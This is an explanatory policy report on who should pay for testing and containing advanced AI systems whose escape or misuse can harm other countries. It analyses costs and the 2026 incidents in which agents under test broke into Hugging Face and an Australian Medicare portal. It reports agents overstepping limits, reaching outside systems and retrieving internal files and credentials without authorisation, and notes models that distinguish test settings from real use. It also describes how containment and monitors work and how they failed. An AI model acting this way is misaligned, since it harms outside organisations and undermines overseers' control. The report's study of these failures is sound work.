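# Who Should Pay to Test and Contain AI Systems That Can Cause Harm Abroad

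## Testing, containment and the states involved

Companies that build advanced AI systems usually test them before release and try to contain them during the tests. Both precautions protect people abroad, because a system trained in one country can harm people, computers or property in another. Testing and containment take money and time, and there is no settled view on how the developer, the state where it operates and the states where harm may occur should divide the cost. The question became a practical one in 2026, when several systems under test reached outsiders' computers.

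### Tests and containment

A pre-deployment test is an evaluation of an AI system for dangerous capabilities or conduct before the developer releases it to users. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) defines testing as producing evidence under set conditions and evaluation as judging that evidence against criteria, though most people in the field use the two words interchangeably. In a typical test of hacking ability, the testers build a mock network, hide a piece of text (a "flag") in it, give the system a command line and other tools, and tell it to fetch the flag. Then they count how often it succeeds.

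Released models refuse many requests for help with an attack, but a refusal reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got around it. Testers therefore often want a version with the safeguards weakened or switched off. Developers frequently supplied such versions to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). CAISI, a safety institute (a government body that evaluates advanced AI systems), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the same source. *Securing AI testing environments*, by Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), classes tests of such versions as higher-risk, along with tests in which the system can run code or reach credentials and networks.

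The risk comes from how AI agents work. An agent uses tools to take actions as well as answering questions. Ordinary software that fails a test keeps failing it until a programmer changes the software, as Lu points out, whereas an agent can plan again, try another tool or look for a different way in, all within a single run. The testers give the agent a goal and leave the method open. If the intended path is blocked, a path out of the test environment may help the agent reach the goal, and simulating the network does not guarantee that no such path exists.

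Containment means the technical and organisational measures that keep a system under test from reaching outside systems and protect its weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model, with or without its safeguards. Lu describes a nested design. The agent works in an inner sandbox, where testers may relax safeguards to watch what it does. Monitors, shutdown controls and records sit outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot alter them. An outer boundary surrounds all of this and must hold throughout. Shutting the agent down is a poor substitute for that boundary, because it does not necessarily undo changes the agent has already made to another organisation's system.

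Containment can fail because an agent is capable enough to overcome it or because somebody set it up badly. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, compared the year's incidents and found both. OpenAI's agents overcame isolation that the company had intended to hold. In the Anthropic and Google cases, an outside tester's supposedly closed environment had a live internet connection, though for Google Raftari relied only on press reports and the statements in them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave agents internet access on purpose, to match what a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real people (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A government tester meant to reduce risk can therefore itself be a source of harm.

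### Three routes across a border

Harm from an AI system can reach another country by escape from a test, by misuse after release, or by malfunction after release.

Containment is meant to stop AI systems from escaping. The closest thing to an official definition of escape comes from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from three US agencies. (The guidance says "super intelligence" instead of AI because of an executive order on the wording of official documents, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.) It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. "Uninstructed" actions are those that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*,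 the new element is that the AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target, as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

The definition also covers incidents after release, but the best-known cases come from development and testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI agents also got into an Australian government health website that included a Medicare statistics portal, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action in training or evaluation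 that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimated that about half reached an outside party. The count comes from a single company that sells security, but even a much lower figure would mean that escapes are not isolated events.

Misuse requires a human wrongdoer, who directs a released system at a victim. The victim may live in a different country from both the wrongdoer and the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. Someone who steals a system's weights can misuse it even before its release, and the developer then has no way to withdraw it.

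A malfunction can cause harm without a wrongdoer. For example, an agent that a hospital abroad uses to tidy its files might delete the wrong ones. Bengio and colleagues count both unreliability and loss of control as malfunction. The line between malfunction and misuse is not always clear. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. The US agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, which would make them misuse.

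Testing and containment affect these routes to harm differently, which matters for deciding who should pay. Testing before release can reveal a capability that criminals would exploit or a fault that would hurt customers, and so reduces misuse and malfunction. But it requires running a dangerous system, often with its safeguards off, which creates a chance of escape. A government that paid for more tests but no more containment could therefore reduce one risk to foreigners while adding to another. Bengio and colleagues report that a dangerous capability may go unnoticed until after release even when a system is tested, because models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use.

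### The parties, and an argument about where a test takes place

The developer trains the system, chooses its safeguards and decides when to release it. Outside testers include companies, non-profit groups and safety institutes, and their access varies widely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the word "audit" for third-party assessment with deep, secure access to non-public information, which many testers lack. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that testers often share a single connection to the model and soon hit its usage limits, and that some get days of access where they used to get weeks. Developers grant this access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, has said that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies.

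The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, defined the main terms for states in its *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The state of origin is the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the risky activities "are planned or are carried out". The "State likely to be affected", or state at risk, becomes an affected state if harm occurs in its territory. The articles have no separate category for states that host servers. These states are easy to forget, but an agent may run on machines in a country that has no other connection to it.

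In a hypothetical case, a developer in Canada finishes a model and hires a testing company in Estonia. The company rents servers in Singapore and runs a hacking exercise on them with the model's safeguards off, but it misconfigures the network. The model gets onto the open internet and wipes patient records at a hospital in Chile.

Chile is indisputably the affected state. Singapore looks like the state of origin if what matters is where the agent ran, but its government may reply that a foreign customer rented the machines and that it did not know what was on them. Estonia can say that its company only carried out an order. Canada can say that nothing dangerous happened on its soil, but the others will answer that the Canadian developer commissioned the test, removed the safeguards and stood to profit from the release. The Commission's terms "planned" and "carried out" arguably cover all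 three states, and its nineteen articles contain no formula for dividing the duties of prevention among several states of origin.

The arrangement could easily be more complicated. If the Estonian company had reached the model through the developer's own connection, the model would have run on the developer's servers, perhaps in a fourth country, while its tools ran in Singapore. Cross-border testing is ordinary. According to an opinion piece for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, when the US company Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, the UK institute was the only non-American body with access to assess its safety.

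The label carries legal duties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state must address a threat to life that arises on its territory and takes effect in another. If three governments can each say the other two are responsible, each has an excuse to let someone else pay.

### Five kinds of cost

The bill has five parts, and a payment scheme can easily cover one and miss the others.

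The tests take computing power, staff time and work to build tasks hard enough to be informative. Testers told Axios that the larger tests now use so much computing power that some are becoming unaffordable.

Maintaining competent testers is a separate expense, because the people who can design such tests need salaries between tests. The UK institute recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, according to CEPA's contributor, and people who could work at those laboratories are expensive to keep. A fee for each test is a poor way to fund this, because skilled staff and secure premises cost much the same in a quiet month as in a busy one.

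Containment and security include the isolated network, the monitoring, the people who read the logs and the protection of the weights. Lu acknowledges that it takes more computation, human effort or time to add a second supervisor to check an agent's proposed actions, to confirm independently that a shutdown worked and to keep fuller records of each run. Teams could lower the cost of each further evaluation by sharing thoroughly checked infrastructure, though Lu leaves open which of those checks would still hold in a new setting.

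While a system waits for its tests, the developer can't sell it and customers go without any benefit it would bring them. Testers face delays too. After its incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and it resumed most evaluation activity only around the start of October 2026, once it had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. A scheme that reimburses only invoiced expenses would not compensate anyone for delay, which may well be the most harmful part of testing for a developer racing its rivals.

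Those four together make up prevention cost. Residual harm, the fifth kind, is the harm still expected after all the preventive measures are in place. Victims bear it unless somebody compensates them. Less prevention leaves more of this harm, so deciding to spend nothing on containment also places a burden, mostly on people who had no part in the decision.

### Paying before harm and paying after it

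Compensation follows an injury and requires a victim, a cause and a sum. Prevention costs money whether or not harm would have occurred, and when it works there is no victim, which makes it hard to show that the money was well spent. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that research on responsible AI has advanced a good deal on preventing harm and much less on liability and compensation afterwards. Who should pay for prevention and who should pay compensation can have different answers. For example, a state at risk that helps pay for a secure test facility does not thereby agree to bear the loss if the facility leaks.

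Still, a rule about compensation can change what a developer spends on prevention. If a developer faces a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million claim, a network check that removes the risk is worth $5 million to it. If the check costs $1 million, the developer will buy it even if no regulator requires it. This incentive weakens if the developer doubts it will have to pay. To be compensated, the victim has to trace the damage to the right company and find a court that will hear the case, and the company has to have the money.

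Where those conditions fail, the central problem is that the developer and its home state decide how much to spend on prevention, while part of the benefit goes to people abroad. In another invented example, a further $10 million of containment would cut expected harm by $30 million, $5 million of it at home and $25 million abroad. The countries together would gain $20 million. But a home government that counts only its own residents would see a benefit of $5 million for the $10 million spent, and the developer may see even less because it does not bear all of the harm at home.

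Developers left to themselves would still pay for some security and logging, because a company whose weights are stolen loses its product, and an escape damages its reputation and may lead to an investigation. They have less reason to pay for measures that mostly benefit others, such as another week of tests for a kind of misuse that would mainly hurt people in other countries. The states at risk would welcome that spending, but they do not choose the tests or control the containment, and they may learn of a test only after something has gone wrong.

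## What testing and containment cost and who pays now

Early estimates made testing look very cheap. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) put the price of a high-quality set of pre-deployment evaluations at around $235,000. Wilson, then a policy analyst at the US-based Center for AI Policy, was answering the claim that mandatory tests would hold American companies back in a race with China, so she compared that price with the cost of training. It was 0.12% of the estimated $191 million that Google spent on training Gemini, and 0.3% of the $78 million that OpenAI spent on GPT-4.

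Wilson called this "back-of-the-napkin math" and did not itemise the $235,000. The figure probably comes from a report that the Center for AI Policy had published about two weeks earlier, in late October 2024, which put evaluations of the most powerful models at less than 0.5% of upfront training costs. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the heaviest set of duties then under discussion for general-purpose models in the EU would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. Both organisations wanted stricter rules and so had a reason to prefer low estimates, although The Future Society described its assumptions as very conservative. A bigger problem is that the tests have changed since these figures were published.

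### Why long tests cost more

A test that only asks a model questions is cheap to run and easy to shorten. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, researchers cut the computing for one large set of questions by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. The best such saving for tests of agents is a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each task is a long chain of actions and the tester has to pay for the whole chain to get one result.

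The price depends heavily on the length of the chain. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, which is less than $2 an attempt. The research group Epoch AI allowed up to $300 and 72 hours for each attempt at its new benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematics problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), one run through the benchmark cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then made further attempts with a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which brought the total for that model to more than $220,000, almost as much as Wilson allowed for a whole set of evaluations.

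Epoch AI's mathematics results show how the budget affects what testers find, and although mathematics is not a safety test, a long hacking exercise costs money in the same way. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the benchmark run and five when extra attempts were included. Every successful attempt at the three additional problems cost more than $300, and the most expensive cost $1,384. A tester who stopped at the original limit would probably have concluded that the model could not solve them.

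Failed attempts used nearly all of the $220,000. The successful ones together cost less than $6,000, according to Epoch AI's figures. An agent stops early if it finds an answer, but otherwise keeps going until its budget runs out. In a safety test, failure is the reassuring result, so it costs more to show that a model probably can't do something dangerous than to show that it can.

Repeating tests also raises the cost. Suppose a model can carry out a certain attack on one attempt in ten. Eight attempts will miss this 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power), and a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success needs 29. At $300 per attempt, that is $8,700 for one task and nearly $600,000 for a set of 68. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they may not be. Testers can't ignore an attack that works one time in ten, because a criminal can also try 29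 times.

Checking whether an agent is reliable also takes repeated runs. The Hugging Face article cites an agent whose success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, or about $36,000 for each of the nine models. Wilson's figure could therefore still pay for a decent set of short agentic tests, but it would cover few long ones.

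Some tests require expensive purchases before anyone runs a model. Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios in July 2026 about a request for a harder version of a well-known hacking benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to do this responsibly, his team would have to buy information about such flaws, called zero-days, for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Wilson's whole budget would buy two to four of them.

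One leading AI company told Canal not to worry, because its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the testers money, but only by letting the model practise on other people's systems without the owners' consent. Those owners, many of them presumably abroad, would bear the risk.

There is a case for paying for expensive tests early, because governments and companies that want time to prepare have to find a dangerous capability while it is still expensive to use. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, said that a thorough evaluation of AI capabilities costs millions of dollars a year, while the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold annually. On those rates, if a tester has to spend $1,000 to bring out a dangerous capability today, a criminal could do the same next year for about $1 to $110.

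Large developers can still afford testing. Wilson cited a forecast that training a leading model would cost $1 billion by 2027, and 0.5% of that is $5 million, about twenty times her own estimate of testing costs. But many of the people who run independent tests have much smaller budgets than these developers.

The budget would also have to cover more tests if testers started earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, a London start-up that tests models for deception, argues that a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests, so release is no longer the barrier that matters. If he is right, outside testers should examine a model several times while the developer trains it. Each examination would cost money and require the developer to open its unfinished work to outsiders.

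### What security and waiting cost

Containment is harder to price, partly because organisations don't separate it from their ordinary security. METR (2026) published an unusually detailed account of two attacks on its own systems, which shows what a testing organisation has to buy. After the attacks, METR hired a head of security, planned to add a full-time security engineer and got more help from an outside security company. It also separated its public websites from its internal systems and extended its monitoring. METR does not give prices for any of this.

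Most of these measures keep intruders out rather than contain an agent, but they matter for the same reason, which is that METR has access to unreleased models and to models with their safeguards off. In May 2026, attackers who may have been after access to frontier models probed METR's systems for weak points. As far as METR can tell, they got nothing, though it had accidentally left some sensitive model output within their reach. Each additional outside tester gives attackers another place to steal access from, and each has to pay for its own security.

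The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and giving it its own high-security computing facilities. The expanded centre would cost an estimated $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. These sums cover staff and evaluations as well as security, so containment accounts for only part of them. A fee of a few hundred thousand dollars per model would not cover costs on that scale unless a great many models were tested.

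Developers may spend much more than that internally. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses 20% of its computing to monitor its own systems. The article mentions this only in passing and doesn't explain what counts as monitoring, so the figure is weak evidence. If it is even roughly right, monitoring takes a far larger share of a developer's resources than Wilson expected evaluations to take.

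Delay could cost even more. If a developer expects a new model to earn $1 billion a year, each week that tests hold up the release loses or postpones about $19 million in sales, some eighty times Wilson's price for the tests. The actual loss depends on whether the tests are really what is delaying the release and whether a rival releases a model first, which only the developer can judge. A pause in training after an incident would add to the cost.

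This helps to explain the shrinking test periods that testers described to Axios in July 2026. A developer can save far more by cutting two weeks from the tests than by refusing to pay for them. Covering the testers' expenses would not change that, nor would it help a tester who can afford a long series of attempts but reaches the usage limit on the second day.

### How outside testers pay their way

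Developers pay for their own internal tests and for much of the independent testing. They often give independent testers credits, which are prepaid use of a model, rather than cash. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face, it used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to TNW. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes METR's statement that "we did not take payment from OpenAI for this independent assessment".

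Because METR refused a fee, its staff didn't depend on OpenAI for their wages on that assignment and could publish unwelcome findings without losing a payment. But METR still needed OpenAI's permission for access and OpenAI's credits to read the agents' more than 70,000 messages. It did much of the reading with an OpenAI model from the same family as the agents under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. If someone else had paid for the computing, METR would still have needed OpenAI's permission.

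Free credits can also make it harder for a tester to notice and stop theft. In March 2026 a thief stole a key to METR's account for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR says it didn't notice partly because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and produce so many error messages that a few more did not stand out. It also says that because a developer had given it the credits for free, no bill arrived and no spending limit stopped the thief. The developer bore the cost, which was presumably less than the credits' $600,000 value.

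Charities pay for some of the work. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, issued a call for proposals on measuring AI capabilities, arguing that plans for governing AI rely on accurate evaluations. A grant can pay for the design of a test, which is useful to everyone afterwards, and it leaves the tester free to criticise any developer, but it can't give the tester access to an unreleased model.

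In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguish paying for evaluations from controlling them. They see a good argument for AI companies paying most of the cost, since the companies stand to gain the most from advanced models. But a company that designs or interprets the tests of its own product has a reason to be lenient, and so does an outside tester that needs repeat business from the company. They also consider having safety institutes develop the tests, which provides independence and good security but requires a lot of public money.

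The present arrangement does not achieve this separation. The developer does pay for much of the outside testing, as Thurnherr and colleagues would want, but it does so by giving testers access and credits, so it also decides how much testing there will be. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seem "downstream" of companies letting testers in voluntarily. He is surely right about the windows and the access, but benchmarks are expensive for other reasons too, as Epoch AI's bill shows, and a legal right of access would not make a 72-hour attempt any cheaper.

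### What governments pay

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that wants CAISI to grow, estimated that the agency would need at least $84 million a year to do the work set for it by the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI's operating budget at the time was only $15 million. IFP's estimate covers standards and monitoring of the field as well as evaluations. A developer could spend $5 million on tests, a third of CAISI's budget, without exceeding 0.5% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run.

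These accounts mostly describe CAISI testing American companies' models. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that the agency's May 2026 agreements cover Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. When CAISI tests an xAI model, the state of origin pays to check a product of its own industry, and people in other countries benefit without contributing.

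Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind before release, and at least three of those companies are American. The institute's own staff design and run the evaluations, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, so British taxpayers pay for the staff and their expertise. The developers provide access to the models. The CEPA opinion piece does not specify who pays for the computing when the institute runs a long test on an American model, and computing may now be a large part of the cost.

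Britain, a state at risk from AI systems made elsewhere, already pays to test them. According to CEPA's contributor, the institute it funds found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the system. This testing made an American product safer for users everywhere, so people in Chile got the same protection as people in London, although Chile paid nothing.

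Britain itself benefits from its testing. Within a week of getting access to Claude Mythos, the institute published an evaluation warning that the model could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. A government that learns this early can start to protect its own power stations and hospitals. The institute also has expertise and a reputation that other governments would like to have. These private benefits may be why a state at risk is willing to pay at all, and they suggest that it will spend most on the dangers it worries about at home.

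Paying has not given Britain any power over the developers, however. The institute can't make a company fix a fault or delay a release, and it depends on agreements for access. When the institute tests a model from Google DeepMind, which is a London laboratory, Britain can fairly be called a state of origin as well as a state at risk.

Other countries are setting up their own institutes. CEPA's contributor lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries with newer ones, and worries that companies will face a patchwork of standards. CAISI and UK AISI both have agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and if each institute runs the same long test on the same model, somebody pays for it twice. The Hugging Face article describes the same duplication among laboratories, academics, auditors and journalists, who repeat one another's work because hardly anyone shares the detailed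 records. It proposes a common format for results, so that the next team can spend its money on a new question.

Some test results are too dangerous to share in full. A complete record of how a model broke into a network is close to a set of instructions, and a developer may not want a foreign government to have it. Repeating some tests is also worth the money, because a second institute can catch the first one's mistakes. But a country with a small budget would surely get more from sharing the cost of a good test than from running a poor one of its own, which is part of the appeal of pooled funding.

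In June 2026 the European Union set up a panel of 60 independent experts under the AI Act. The panel can issue an alert about a general-purpose model that poses a concrete risk across the Union, which allows the European Commission to use its powers of investigation. According to TNW, these rules leave open who would pay for the computing, a question that matters more after METR's $400,000 inquiry.

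The table sets out the present division of costs, with the gaps in what the payers and commentators have disclosed.

| Kind of cost | Who pays now | Figures available | Not disclosed in these accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | Developers, for their own tests and through free credits for some outside ones; governments and charities for part of the rest | About $235,000 for a set of evaluations in 2024 (Wilson); over $220,000 for one model on one long benchmark in 2026 (Epoch AI) | Who paid for Epoch AI's computing; who pays for computing when UK AISI tests an American model |
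| Keeping competent testers | Governments, for safety institutes; outside groups, with help from charities | $15 million a year for all of CAISI's work, against an estimated need of $84 million (IFP) | How much of CAISI's budget goes on testers |
| Containment and security | The developer or tester that runs the system | $155–275 million to set up a proposed secure US centre and $67–155 million a year to run it, evaluations included (Federation of American Scientists) | The price of METR's security measures; what OpenAI's reported 20% of computing covers |
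| Delay | The developer, through later sales; customers, through later use | About $19 million a week in the invented case of a model earning $1 billion a year | What a week of testing costs any actual developer |
| Residual harm | The people and organisations harmed, unless somebody compensates them | No general estimate | How much harm developers expect to remain after their precautions |

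## Who bore the costs of the 2026 testing incidents

When agents under test got into other people's systems in 2026, the developers mostly paid to find out what their agents had done, and the affected organisations paid to check and repair their own systems. Nobody had agreed to this division beforehand. The division is easiest to follow in Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response, which Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, used to compile a timeline.

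### The Medicare breach

In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and which lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI expected it to use published statistics. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's later statement, the model had trouble getting the figure and found a way into a non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It retrieved internal files as well as aggregate statistics. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

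The task was unrelated to hacking, so a scheme that paid for containment only during tests of dangerous capabilities would not have covered this run, even though it involved a capable agent with live internet access and reduced safeguards.

Reports of the case give different dates, mostly because eastern Australia was 17 hours ahead of San Francisco at the time.

| Event | Eastern Australia | San Francisco |
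|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June, 4–5 am | 18 June, 11 am–noon |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 12 August | 11 August |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September, 2.42 am | 9 September, 9.42 am |
| Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 24 September | 23 September |
| OpenAI apologises | 29 September | 28 September |

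The email came 83 days after the breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) counts 84 because it uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach, which it discovered while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company then waited another 29 days because it wanted to investigate and give Australia a full account.

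The email went to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, which Services Australia staff checked once a day. They read it almost 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 pm that day. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

The weakness therefore stayed open for 88 days after the agent had used it, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it too. Australia's handling took about five of those days. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and Australia had reacted as quickly as it did, the portal would have closed about four weeks earlier. Australia bore the risk of the delay, although OpenAI could have sent an early email at almost no cost.

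OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, more or less conceded this at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, where he said it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed with a suggestion that Services Australia might never have found the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Late notice was still worth something to Australia, and a rule that made companies pay only for the incidents they reported would give them a reason to keep quiet. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting. (The duty to notify in international law falls on states, whereas here a company wrote to an agency.)

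Better monitoring lets OpenAI warn governments sooner. Kwon said that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during tests and had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI pays for that monitoring, but governments abroad also benefit because they can fix a weakness within days.

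### What Australia paid for

Services Australia's security staff had to work out whether the email was genuine, and analysts continued working overnight. Penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points, helped confirm the fault. Staff checked logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI had not mentioned, and the agency formed a technical team to repair the code. Researchers who relied on the portal lost access to it.

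The Australian Signals Directorate then contacted OpenAI and helped with a forensic investigation, and the government set up a taskforce to review how it responds to such incidents, Information Age reports. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government site. The government also began a wider review of its computer systems. The breach strengthened its case for the dedicated AI safety legislation it plans for 2027.

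Information Age doesn't give the cost of any of this work, most of which salaried officials did alongside their other duties. If the response took fifty officials a month, at US$12,000 each, it would have cost US$600,000. That figure is invented, but it may be a reasonable order of magnitude for a breach that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called "relatively minor".

It would also be hard to decide how much of the cost OpenAI caused. The forensic work and the log search were necessary only because the agent had broken in. But the portal was an old system with a weakness that Australia would have had to repair anyway, and a criminal might have found it first. New legislation will apply to other developers too. A fair claim against OpenAI would probably cover the investigation, part of the cost of repairing the portal in a hurry, and little of the rest.

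Australia could not rely on OpenAI's word in place of an investigation. OpenAI's first email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys, and officials repeated this in a briefing for Gallagher on 18 September that described the incident as low impact. Ten days later, OpenAI's statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the email using "credentials" in a narrower sense. But if the government had closed the matter after the email, it would have relied on an incomplete account.

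There appears to be no public report that Australia has claimed compensation or that OpenAI has paid any. Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences", and his government sought advice on whether to refer the case to the federal police, but a prosecution could punish OpenAI without repaying Services Australia. Australia also has reasons not to press a claim, one of which is that the provable loss is small. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, in The Straits Times, reports another, which is that the country wants investment in data centres, including a very large one outside Sydney in which OpenAI is involved. An apology and some technical help may therefore be worth more to a government than a lawsuit over a few hundred thousand dollars.

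### What OpenAI paid for

OpenAI's largest disclosed expense is the review of its own records, which cost more than US$500,000 a day by early October, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 dedicated GPUs, the chips that run AI models. That is about $3 per chip per hour, which looks like the price of computing alone, with little left to pay the people who read the results.

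Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that OpenAI expects the review to take months. At the rate OpenAI has given, three months would cost about $45 million, and one month would be enough to use up CAISI's annual budget. OpenAI released that figure a few days before the hearing, when it had a strong incentive to show that it was taking the matter seriously. Only a small part of the cost is due to the Medicare breach, since the review goes back to November 2025 and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations around the world.

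OpenAI is now paying to find out from its logs what its agents did. It has also blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead. Doing this earlier might have made research tasks less realistic, but it would probably have prevented the Medicare breach and avoided some of the expense of the logs.

Kwon told the hearing that the share of OpenAI's computing used to improve alignment (making models do what people intend) had risen substantially to a "low double-digit percentage". This may be a different quantity from the 20% that TNW reported for monitoring.

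OpenAI also promised Australia funding for cyber defences and a local task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Much of this help will take the form of OpenAI's own products. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that Australian government and industry bodies will get technical assistance and credits from the Daybreak for Frontline Defenders fund. Daybreak is OpenAI's service for finding and fixing security flaws with AI. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes the fund as a $1 billion global commitment to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) specifies that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which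 the company wants recipients to use within six months.

OpenAI set up the fund for water companies, electricity grids, local governments and similar bodies, starting in the United States, and not as compensation for the Medicare breach. It announced the fund on 3 September, a week before it told Australia about the breach. NDTV Profit gives no figure for Australia's share. The credits could help an Australian hospital repair its systems, but they may also turn some recipients into paying customers, and they don't pay Services Australia's analysts for their night work.

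Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations should spend more on protecting their websites against agents. He has a point, because criminals will use agents too and no developer's containment will stop them. But it would be a wasteful response to escapes from OpenAI's own tests, because thousands of organisations would each have to buy protection against a hazard that OpenAI could have reduced for all of them by restricting its own network.

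### Paused training and a shelved model

The developers also accepted delays. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success) for models it was preparing to release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). By 25 September it had paused again, stopping training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models. IT-Online reports that it will resume only when it is confident that additional safeguards are in place. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety evaluations.

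Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Neither company has said what these pauses cost. If a two-week pause delayed a release by two weeks, it would cost $38 million in sales, using the earlier invented figure of $19 million a week. The log review costs about $3.5 million a week. The pauses may therefore have been the largest cost of the incidents, and the developers bore most of it, along with customers who had to wait.

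However, the companies chose when to pause and for how long, and they had their own reputations to protect. Pausing evaluations, unlike pausing training, also means that outsiders learn less about a model during the pause.

### Other victims and other sources

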